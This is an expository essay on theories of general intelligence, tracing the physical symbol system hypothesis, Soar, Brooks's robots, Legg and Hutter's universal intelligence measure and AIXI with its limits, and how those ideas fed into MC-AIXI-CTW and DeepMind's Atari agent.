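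The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", where "general" means roughly the scope of human action. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system of adequate size could become generally intelligent if organised in the right way, which the hypothesis does not specify. Newell and Simon compared it to the germ theory of disease, under which doctors know what kind of cause to look for but must still find the particular germ. They denied that there was any single "intelligence principle" and stressed that their claim was empirical and could be false.

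The physical symbol system hypothesis is hard to disprove in practice. General-purpose computers nearly meet the definition of a symbol system, so any AGI that ran on one would seem to support the claim that such systems are sufficient for intelligence, even if it were a neural network built without any knowledge of Newell and Simon's work. The claim that symbol systems are necessary is easier to disprove in principle, but testing it on a neural network would require an agreed way to tell whether the network's weights and activity amount to symbols, and researchers have none. Newell and Simon's second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb), came closer to describing how to build an intelligent program, and the record of their own programs is better evidence about this hypothesis than about the first.

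### Soar and unified theories of cognition

Means-ends analysis also failed to explain some of what people did. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit. A person who learns that D is 5 concludes that T is 0, because the last column adds D to D. Comparing the current state with the goal does not explain this step, which depends on a small piece of knowledge specific to the situation. Newell and Simon began to write such knowledge as *production rules*, each with a condition and an action. The computer checks the rules against a shared working memory and carries out the action of a rule whose condition holds.

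Newell had larger ambitions for this format. In 1973 he complained that cognitive psychologists were studying separate effects one experiment at a time, and argued that they already had enough data to constrain theories covering a wide range of behaviour. He later called these *unified theories of cognition*, the subject of his 1987 Harvard lectures and 1990 book. He thought a unified theory should be an *architecture*, the fixed mechanisms that acquire and use knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. His example was Soar, which he and John Laird began in 1982 and developed with Paul Rosenbloom. He did not claim it was the only candidate. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) calls a cognitive architecture "a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence".

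At the start of the Tower of Hanoi, the small disc can go to peg B or C, and Soar's rules propose both moves. If another rule ranks C higher, Soar makes that move. If no rule decides between them, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It then sets up the subproblem of choosing a move and works on it with the same machinery, perhaps by simulating each move and looking further ahead. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has chosen an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out. GPS set a subgoal only when it could not apply an operator, whereas Soar can set one for any gap in its knowledge.

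Once Soar has resolved an impasse, *chunking* saves the result as a new rule. Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result to find which facts about the original situation they used. Those facts become the new rule's condition and the result becomes its action, so the same situation no longer causes an impasse. Soar can then quickly recognise what to do instead of deliberating slowly, much as a person can after practice.

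*Tower-Noticing Triggers Strategy-Change in the Tower of Hanoi* (Ruiz and Newell, 1989) uses a Soar model to explain how people improve at the puzzle. People begin with guided trial and error, and some later discover the recursive strategy of moving the smaller tower out of the way, moving the disc beneath it and then putting the tower back on top. Two people who discovered this strategy had noticed and used the smaller towers within the pile, unlike a third, who never found it. Three people provide little evidence, but the model addresses the kind of detail that Newell and his colleagues said in 1958 a theory should explain.

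Soar could work on a wide range of tasks. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, reported running it on 13 standard toy problems and on small versions of several larger systems. The main test was R1, a program of 3,300 rules that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. The Soar version reproduced about a quarter of what R1 could do, which persuaded the researchers that they could reproduce the rest. Chunking worked on every task they gave it, and what Soar learned on one problem could help with others, though only with related ones. They said Soar still lacked several abilities, including acquiring new tasks automatically, creating new representations and interacting with an outside environment. GPS had also left the first two to its programmers.

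By 2022 Soar had been in use for decades. Laird reported Soar agents for more than 20 real robots, agents that ran for 30 days without interruption, and memories that held millions of items without making decisions too slow for real-time use. He graded Soar on 15 capabilities, giving it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five and "no" on two (a sense of self and common-sense knowledge). He admitted that a stricter grader might lower many of the yeses to "partial", because his group had tended to treat success on several tasks as proof of a universal ability. Even Rosie, an agent that learns new tasks from an instructor's spoken or written directions, depends on knowledge its designers built in. After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird wrote, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

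*NL2GenSym* (2025) addresses the encoding problem by using language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules. If this works well, it will save programmers a great deal of labour, but it would be an awkward success for the theory, because a system not designed from Newell's principles would be supplying the part those principles left out.

### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this line of research had started with the wrong problem. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers who gave a program a tidy symbolic description had already done the hard part, which was to pick out what mattered in a messy world. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than to get from those animals to human reasoning, and Brooks took this as a sign that seeing and moving were the harder problems. He built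 robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Layers of simple behaviours linked their sensors to their motors, and the robots used their sensors again whenever they needed information.

One of the robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without any stored plan for fetching a can. One behaviour drove it towards anything shaped like a table, and another lined it up with anything shaped like a can. When the robot stopped moving, its arm reached out, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers.

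Herbert is good evidence that purposeful behaviour does not require a symbolic model of the world, and Brooks was right that researchers had been doing the hard part of the work for their programs. But the physical symbol system hypothesis concerns intelligence of human scope, so a robot that collects cans cannot refute it. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh similarly argued in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that much of what people do depends on concepts. Someone planning a journey for next month, for example, cannot find out about it by looking around the room. None of Brooks's robots reached that kind of reasoning, including Cog, a humanoid upper body that his group began building in 1993. Soar's developers came to accept that purely symbolic descriptions "abstract away critical details", as Laird puts it, and added a system for images and three-dimensional shapes.

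### What the work led to

The theory did shape working systems. Laird and Rosenbloom trace several lines of influence:

- In planning, GPS's way of setting subgoals became a staple, with the planner STRIPS (1971) as the classic example. A later version of GPS was the first planner to solve a problem in outline before filling in the details, as a traveller might settle on a flight before thinking about how to reach the airport.
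- Two of DENDRAL's developers, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, heard Newell lecture on production rules at Stanford in 1967 and went on to use them for the program's knowledge. DENDRAL was the forerunner of later expert systems. R1, which Digital used every day, grew out of a project to build a large rule-based system that could take instruction. Newell called that project "a first-class failure", but it produced the programming language in which John McDermott wrote R1.
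- In psychology, Newell and two colleagues used the same approach to estimate how long people would take over routine computer tasks, aiming to come within 20 per cent of the actual time.

It is less certain that these results needed the theory. Newell and Simon observed that researchers seemed to have reinvented means-ends analysis and best-first search (always continuing from the most promising position) several times. Production rules had a precedent in the logician Emil Post's 1943 work. A similar question arises today when a program built around a language model gets stuck and breaks its task into smaller ones, which looks much like a Soar impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds of system mechanism by mechanism. It considers whether similarities were inherited or arose independently, since two groups of engineers may only have met the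 same problem.

The main drawback was that a small number of very able people spent several decades on this work, and some of their projects came to nothing. There is little sign that they held anyone else back, apart from their discouraging verdict on brute-force chess. Newell and Simon did report that a demand for theory had slowed researchers in automated theorem proving, who resisted rules of thumb because they couldn't prove that a program using them would always find a proof when one existed. These researchers began to relent only after their programs had repeatedly faced too many possibilities to search. As in LeCun's story about neural networks, they wanted a mathematical guarantee, not a theory of intelligence.

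The limits of GPS and Soar count mainly against this particular theory. It started from problems that somebody had already put into symbols, and it offered little explanation of how a system could arrive at those symbols by itself. A theory that starts from learning would not have the same gap. The rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search is a more general difficulty, because any method that works by considering possibilities needs a way to ignore most of them. Newell and Simon also drew much of their early evidence from logic, chess and puzzles, where the rules are explicit and a few symbols describe the whole situation. Their methods suited those tasks well, which made it easy to overestimate how far the methods would extend to cooking, conversation and driving.

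## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and the AIXI agent

Unlike the designers of GPS and Soar, Marcus Hutter started from an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings and has to learn everything from observations and rewards. He asked which agent would do best if computing power were unlimited. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the question is not trivial even then. A fast enough computer could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but it could not learn to drive a car that way, because nobody has defined the problem of driving exactly, and Moravec's raw power would not supply the definition. Hutter's answer was an ideal agent called AIXI, and he and Shane Legg later derived a measure of intelligence from it.

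### Predicting with every program at once

Hutter built on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and extended in 1978. Intelligence tests often ask which number comes next in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But as Legg and Hutter note, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. People choose 10 because "add 2 each time" is the simpler rule. This preference for the simplest explanation that fits is called Occam's razor, and Solomonoff found an exact way to apply it.

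His method needs a *reference computer*, which can be any computer able to run every possible program, written as a string of 0s and 1s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on that computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost always has very high complexity because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

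Now imagine feeding the reference computer a program made of coin tosses. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chances. Solomonoff took the probability of seeing data x to be the combined probability of all the programs that would produce it:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit, one discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. If only a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program remain, their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shorter one gets 80 per cent of the total weight.

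This method learns quickly. Suppose the shortest program that generates the sequence has K bits. Let the error at each step be (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the method gave to the bit that actually came. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 × K, which is about 34.7 for K = 100. Each time the method gives the correct bit less than an even chance, it adds more than 0.25 to the total, so for K = 100 this can happen at most 138 times. Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences with a random element, such as the tosses of a biased coin, as long as a computer can calculate the true probabilities.

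The choice of reference computer makes little difference here. Any such computer can run another's programs once it has a translation program. Switching computers changes the complexity of any string by at most the length of that program, so the limit on errors also shifts by at most a fixed amount.

### From prediction to action

A weather forecaster does not change the weather, but an agent's actions affect what it will see next. Hutter therefore used programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. Each program describes one way the world might work. At step t, AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

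a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The programs q in the last sum are those that would have produced everything AIXI has seen so far and would go on to produce one particular imagined future. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

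1. Add up the weights of the programs that lead to an imagined future. The result is the weight of that future.
2. Multiply it by the total reward in that future.
3. Work backwards from the last step. Each Σ adds up the possible responses of the world, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then.
4. Take the action that begins the best plan.

AIXI maximises its expected total reward up to its horizon, averaged over every computable world that fits its experience, with simpler worlds counting more. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy in the mixture ξ, where a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

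The rule also determines when AIXI explores. Suppose only the 10-bit and 12-bit programs still fit its experience, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The left-hand key gives a reward of 0.3 in both worlds. The right-hand key gives nothing in the 10-bit world and 1 in the 12-bit world. With one move left, AIXI presses the left-hand key, since 0.3 is more than the right-hand key's average reward of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With ten moves left, pressing the left-hand key every time would yield 3 in total. Trying the right-hand key once and then pressing whichever key is better would yield 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.3 = 4.16 on average, so AIXI tries it. Most reinforcement-learning programs need a separate rule to make them experiment, such as pressing a random key one time in ten.

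### The measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to give every possible agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E contains every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
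- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment on the reference computer, so 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns in that environment on average, which lies between 0 and 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

The limit on total reward deals with the problem of the quick agent and the patient explorer. A more common solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.95 for each step of delay. An agent with that discount rate plans only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever fixed horizon is chosen, some tasks need a longer one. Under Legg and Hutter's limit, each environment spreads reward over time in its own way, so the measure needs no discount rate. How much the distant future matters still depends on a choice, however, because it is determined by which environments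 have short programs.

For simple agents, the ranking agrees with common sense. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue does too, because specifying chess takes a fairly long program and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. An agent that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations scores higher than both. A version that remembers the last two steps does better still, since it can discover, for instance, that alternating between "up" and "down" brings reward. Looking ahead also raises the score. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which climbing brings no reward, but sliding down brings 16 times as much as resting at the bottom. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest. For more complicated agents, they acknowledge, it is usually hard to work out which scores higher.

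The measure depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that a machine could pass behavioural tests with a gigantic table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how a machine works, since one with a high score can solve a huge range of problems. They also give no credit for using little computation, so Voss's child would get nothing for running on 20 watts. The child would still get some credit for learning from few examples, because a slow learner misses rewards.

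### How the reference computer can change the ranking

A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. A specialist earns 1 in the third environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three. Computers A and B are two possible reference computers.

| | Bits on A | Weight on A | Bits on B | Weight on B | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
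| Environment 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Environment 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Environment 3 | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.6 |

On computer A, the specialist scores 1 × 0.031 = 0.031 and the generalist scores 0.6 × (0.250 + 0.125 + 0.031) = 0.244. On computer B, the generalist still scores 0.244, but the specialist scores 0.250. The ranking reverses, although the agents are the same, because computer B has a shorter way to specify the third environment, just as a programming language designed for board games might have a one-word command for setting up chess.

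Solomonoff's predictor still works after a change of computer because a few bits more or less hardly affect its total number of errors. In Υ, the number of bits is an exponent in each environment's weight. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, and with a 100-bit translation program a weight could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The simplest environments also have the largest individual weights, and a few bits are a large part of their descriptions.

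If one agent gets more reward than another in every environment, it scores higher whichever reference computer is used. The choice of computer matters when each agent does better than the other in some environments, as is usual with real systems. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this choice could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers. They knew of no elegant way to pick the right computer.

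### What the theorems establish

In 2003 Hutter presented AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expected to be true, and said the rest of his article was meant to make it more precise and support it. Four years later, he and Legg wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. The established results are narrower, and several of the limits come from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote with Leike.

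- *Highest score.* AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference computer. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that the measure adds up.
- *Accurate prediction.* If the true environment μ is computable, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K(μ) ln 2. The result covers only the consequences of actions AIXI takes. It may never learn what would have followed from the others.
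- *Pareto optimality.* No other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This sounded impressive until Leike and Hutter proved that it holds for every agent, including one that does nothing. For any agent, some computable environment rewards exactly the choice that agent makes and punishes the choice of a given rival.
- *Good long-run performance in forgiving worlds.* Suppose the agent considers only environments in which no mistake is permanent and the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. If it also looks far enough ahead, its performance approaches the best possible. To get this result, the designer has to replace the mixture of all computable worlds with a narrower one.

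Hutter gave a simple example to show why no agent can do well everywhere. In one world, pressing the left key on the first move leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and pressing the right key leads to 0 forever. In another world, the keys are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so it will get 0 forever in one of the two worlds. AIXI also has a failing that other agents can avoid. Laurent Orseau proved that it does not approach the best possible average reward in every computable environment, even under a weaker definition that doesn't count such early mistakes against an agent. Tor Lattimore later designed an agent that meets this weaker standard.

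### A definition that nobody can compute

Nobody can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that fits some data requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually print that data and which will run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide such questions. Even with a list of the right programs, planning would take too much computation. With four actions and 16 possible observations at each step, planning ten steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁸ possible futures.

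Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t units of time per step. It follows the program for which it can prove the highest reward, an approach that partly resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Each step still takes on the order of t × 2^l units of time. For programs of just 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is more than 10³⁰. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a badly chosen reference computer can prevent AIXItl from taking any action.

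Legg and Hutter defend using an incomputable definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check this completely, so they test for particular regularities and keep adding better tests. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could have constructed a perfectly regular sequence that passed.

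This is a good defence of having a definition, but it doesn't give engineers a number to improve, and according to Nguyen the field depends on having one. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the closest thing to a usable test was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that also counts running time, and asks for missing letters in sequences of graded difficulty. The sequence a, d, g, j, … has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. Legg and Hutter thought the results were reasonable when people took the test. But it measures only prediction, and a person can be good at predicting letters without being good at deciding what to do.

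### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

AIXI's *prior* is the set of weights it gives to possible worlds before it has any experience, and the reference computer determines these weights. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, even a silly one such as always pressing the left key. This prior gives a very large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates from it.

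Suppose rewards are scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1, and the normal mixture has 0.01 times the weight of the threatening world. The probability of the threatening world is then 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, and disobedience can be worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01. While it obeys, the threatening world and the normal ones produce identical observations, so no amount of experience lowers the 99 per cent probability. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

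AIXI therefore has a weaker claim to being the most intelligent agent. When intelligence is measured with an ordinary reference computer, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure also depends on the choice of reference computer, and with some choices an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference computers unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to pick out the best computers by how briefly each could simulate the others, and found that his method had no solution. Another idea is to accept only computers that can imitate an agreed standard machine with a short translation program. But someone has to choose the standard machine, and the requirement doesn't exclude much, because the bad computer in the example above needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the good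 one.

AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct a bad prior. Lattimore's agent, BayesExp, explores more and eventually does well on average, whatever the reference computer. To do so, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. It could also meet this standard by entering a trap it can never leave, since the best possible reward there is low and easy to obtain. Leike and Hutter do not arrive at a satisfactory definition of optimal behaviour for a general agent.

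These results do not make the theory useless. One of its merits is that it is exact enough for mathematicians to have disproved some of the claims about it. Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence and call that endpoint theoretically well understood. That is reasonable once someone has fixed a reference computer, but different choices of computer can lead to different endpoints, including some foolish ones.

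### The worlds AIXI leaves out and the worlds it counts

AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. If two AIXI agents played a game against each other, each would be part of the other's environment, so neither would consider the true environment, and the guarantee of accurate prediction would no longer apply. An ordinary agent faces a similar problem with other agents as complicated as itself.

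AIXI also cannot treat its own decision-making as something that happens in the world, although it can learn how the world responds to its actions. The formula supplies those actions to each program q as input, and no program has to model how they are produced. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, and people or other machines can inspect that computer, copy it or unplug it.

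The measure, however, includes many worlds that nobody will ever encounter. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. A hospital that wants a machine to read scans has no reason to care how it does in a world with two buttons and nothing to see. Yet simple worlds count for far more in the measure, with a weight of about 0.03 for a world that takes 5 bits to specify and about 10⁻³⁰ for one that takes 100 bits.

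Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it has to start from some assumption, and simplicity is the least arbitrary one. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their weighted sum, because it concerns an average that treats all worlds alike. Their reply is a good one for an agent that starts with no knowledge. But the builders of an AI system know a great deal about the world it will operate in, and most of what they could usefully build in would hardly affect its score. Υ is therefore a better measure of the ability to learn from nothing than of how useful a system would be to people.

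### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) showed that AIXI could help people write a program, which had been unclear for several years. The paper's agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the structure of the AIXI formula and replaces its two impossible steps.

The agent replaces the sum over all programs with *context tree weighting* (CTW), a method from data compression. Observations and rewards arrive as bits. In a context tree, the most recent bits, read backwards one at a time, determine a path to a leaf, which stores counts of the bits that came next on earlier occasions. If the leaf has counted *a* zeros and *b* ones, the tree predicts a one with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After three ones and no zeros, that is 3.5/4, or 87.5 per cent. The agent averages the predictions of all possible trees up to a certain depth and gives larger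 trees less weight, as AIXI does with longer programs. There are far too many trees to evaluate separately, but CTW computes the exact average in time proportional to the depth. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes a simpler version that keeps a single set of counts for all the bits.

To plan, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It uses the trees to simulate a few steps that might follow an action, then adds up the reward. After several hundred simulations, it compares the average reward for each action. It spends most of its simulations on the actions that look best so far, but occasionally returns to the others in case it has underrated them. This method is called *Monte Carlo tree search*, and programmers were already using it successfully in Go.

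Veness and colleagues tried the agent on nine games without telling it the rules of any. With enough experience and enough simulations, it came close to the best possible play on the eight smaller games. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Game | What the agent had to learn | Steps of experience | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | To find cheese in a maze where different places look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
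| Rock-paper-scissors | That the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Tiger | To listen before choosing between two doors, one of which hides a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | To beat an opponent who plays at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | To play a three-card form of poker against a perfect opponent | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

Planning several steps ahead greatly improved the agent's score in a harder version of the tiger game, in which the agent must stand up to open a door but can hear the tiger only while sitting. The full agent averaged 3.97 points per step, while a version that only compared the possible next actions averaged −0.97.

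The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and anything in a straight line from it, and it could smell food a few squares away. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill had made them harmless, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

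The agent matched or beat two rival programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every game in the comparison. U-Tree also did well on most of the games, but it had no theoretical guarantees and grew too slow for long runs. Both of the new agent's main components had been invented without AIXI. The theory provided a reason to combine them and a way to tell what each was supposed to approximate.

The practical version lacked some of what made AIXI appealing. Calculating when exploration would be worthwhile took too much computation, so the agent had to make random moves while it learned. The researchers also set the depth of the trees, the number of steps to look ahead and the rate of random moves separately for each game. They thought the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound, because the trees would need a prohibitive amount of experience. In 2013, networks from a company Legg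 had co-founded learned to play Atari games from screen images.

### Later versions of AIXI

More recent work has changed one assumption of the theory at a time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes the reward signal and lets the agent pursue any goal that assigns a value to whole histories, including histories that end. For a best policy to exist, the goal must be continuous, meaning roughly that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value. A goal such as "press the red button at least once, however late" fails this condition, because an agent can always put off pressing the button for another step.

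*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent that, unlike AIXI, has no model of the environment. AIQI uses universal prediction to forecast how much reward will follow an action, without forecasting the observations along the way. It first rounds the possible reward totals down to a fixed number of levels, so with ten levels, 0.87 becomes 0.8. The Atari networks also estimated future reward directly, so AIQI gives that family of methods an ideal agent, as AIXI does for methods that plan with a model.

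The most ambitious revision treats the agent as part of its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difficulty of learning among other learners. If two agents are trying to predict each other, each has to predict the other's prediction of its own behaviour, and so on without end. The agents in the paper consider possible *universes*, each containing both the agent and its surroundings, and predict their own actions along with everything else.

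Such an agent can draw conclusions about others from its own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. Suppose instead that the other player is a copy of the agent. If p is the probability that both make the same choice, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and for an exact copy p is close to 1.

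An agent that prefers simple universes already favours the possibility that other agents are similar to it, even if it isn't told that it is facing a copy. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because one program can serve for both. Whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason is disputed. Meulemans and colleagues side with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action causes, and one player's choice does not cause the other's.

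Meulemans and colleagues use a *reflective oracle* to include universes that contain other agents of the same kind. This imaginary device answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device themselves, and it may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. They use it to prove that the true universe is among the possibilities their agents consider, which was not guaranteed when one AIXI met another. The agents' predictions of one another are then consistent, and their behaviour settles into a stable pattern in which each does nearly the best it can, given its beliefs.

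This solves the problem of AIXI's place in the world, but only for an agent that is also impossible to build. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in current AI systems based on language models, which learn to predict actions and observations in a single stream. Developers usually start reinforcement learning from that ability and reward whatever worked in the past. Using the predictions to plan for a future in which other agents are also learning would be closer to the theory, and engineers can test whether it works better without choosing a reference computer.

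## What universal intelligence contributed to DeepMind's systems

In 2010, three years after Shane Legg and Hutter published their measure of universal intelligence in full, Legg founded the London company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games. Google bought it in 2014, according to Edge's short biography *Shane Legg*. If a theory of general intelligence has ever helped people build an important system, it most likely did so at DeepMind, where Legg was in a position to act on the theory he had helped write.

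### The aim of one agent for many tasks

Legg had published the aim before DeepMind existed. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter (2005) wrote that their definition of intelligence also described what they wanted to achieve in machines. Later that year, Fievet (2005) reported in a French magazine article, *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, that a practical version of their test was still to come.

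DeepMind's best-known early result is linked to this definition. In February 2015, the company published an article in *Nature* about a program that had learned to play 49 Atari video games. The article's stated aim was a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of abilities, and it cited Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper for that aim. Legg was one of its authors. The first version, from December 2013, had a similar goal, but Legg was not an author, and Wierstra, Riedmiller and their colleagues cited neither him nor Hutter.

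A citation is weak evidence of influence, because researchers often look for a respectable source for a goal they already have. Legg's position is better evidence, since a founder helps decide what a company works on. He still held the same idea in 2023, when, as the company's chief AGI scientist, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI is by definition about generality. But other people, including Newell and Simon, had wanted general agents without his theory. The theory probably gave DeepMind a clear statement of its aim, but the company would probably have chosen the same aim without it.

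### Fifty-five games instead of every computable world

The test that DeepMind used came from the University of Alberta. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. Joel Veness, a co-author, had led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW. In 2011 he and Legg had also tried to make the measure of universal intelligence computable by scoring agents in worlds generated by short random programs. Veness later moved to DeepMind and co-authored *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed how researchers were using the platform.

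In every game, the agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and gets the change in score as its reward. The emulator can run a hundred times faster than the console, so the agent can play many games in little time. Old commercial games met the three conditions that Bellemare and colleagues wanted: they were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems people might face in practice, and made by somebody else, so researchers could not design the test to suit their own methods.

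The team tuned its agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others, chosen at random from a longer list. One method, which sorted the objects on the screen into classes, did reasonably well on the five but much worse on the 50. Testing it only on the first five would have made it look more general than it was.

The platform keeps the outline of universal intelligence and changes nearly all the details:

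| | Universal intelligence | Arcade Learning Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Every computable one | 55 Atari games |
| Weight of each | Greater for simpler environments | Equal, in a plain average |
| Reward | At most 1 in total | Points on each game's own scale |
| What counts | All reward from the first step | Average score after 5,000 practice games |

The games' different scoring scales made their results hard to combine. Bellemare and colleagues rescaled each game's scores so that 0 and 1 were the worst and best results of simple agents, which pressed keys at random or kept repeating one action. In the shooting game Zaxxon, those agents scored at most about 2 points. A learning agent that scored 3,365 therefore got about 1,700 after rescaling. In its average, this outweighed its results on the other 54 games and made it look far better than a rival that did significantly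 better on 36 games and significantly worse on only 17. The choice of scale can change the ranking, much as the choice of reference computer can in Legg and Hutter's measure, but people can at least see the scale's effect.

Bellemare and colleagues also considered formal measures, including Legg and Veness's. They called these measures conceptually clean but thought much more work was needed to make them as practical as a large set of existing games. Veness had worked on both approaches, so he was well placed to judge. The platform and the theory share the idea of placing one agent in many different environments and giving it only observations and reward, but this idea also had other sources. A competition for programs that could play any game from a description of its rules was running by 2005, and a reinforcement-learning competition had a track in which each agent faced a mix of tasks.

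### How the Atari agent learned

DeepMind called its agent a *deep Q-network* (DQN). The 2013 version repeated these steps:

1. The program converts the last four screens to grey and reduces each to 84 by 84 pixels. A single screen would not show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network takes in these 28,224 numbers. Two convolutional layers process the images, and a layer of 256 units combines the results. The network then outputs a number Q for each available action, which estimates the future reward.
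3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q. It begins by acting entirely at random, and over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to one in ten.
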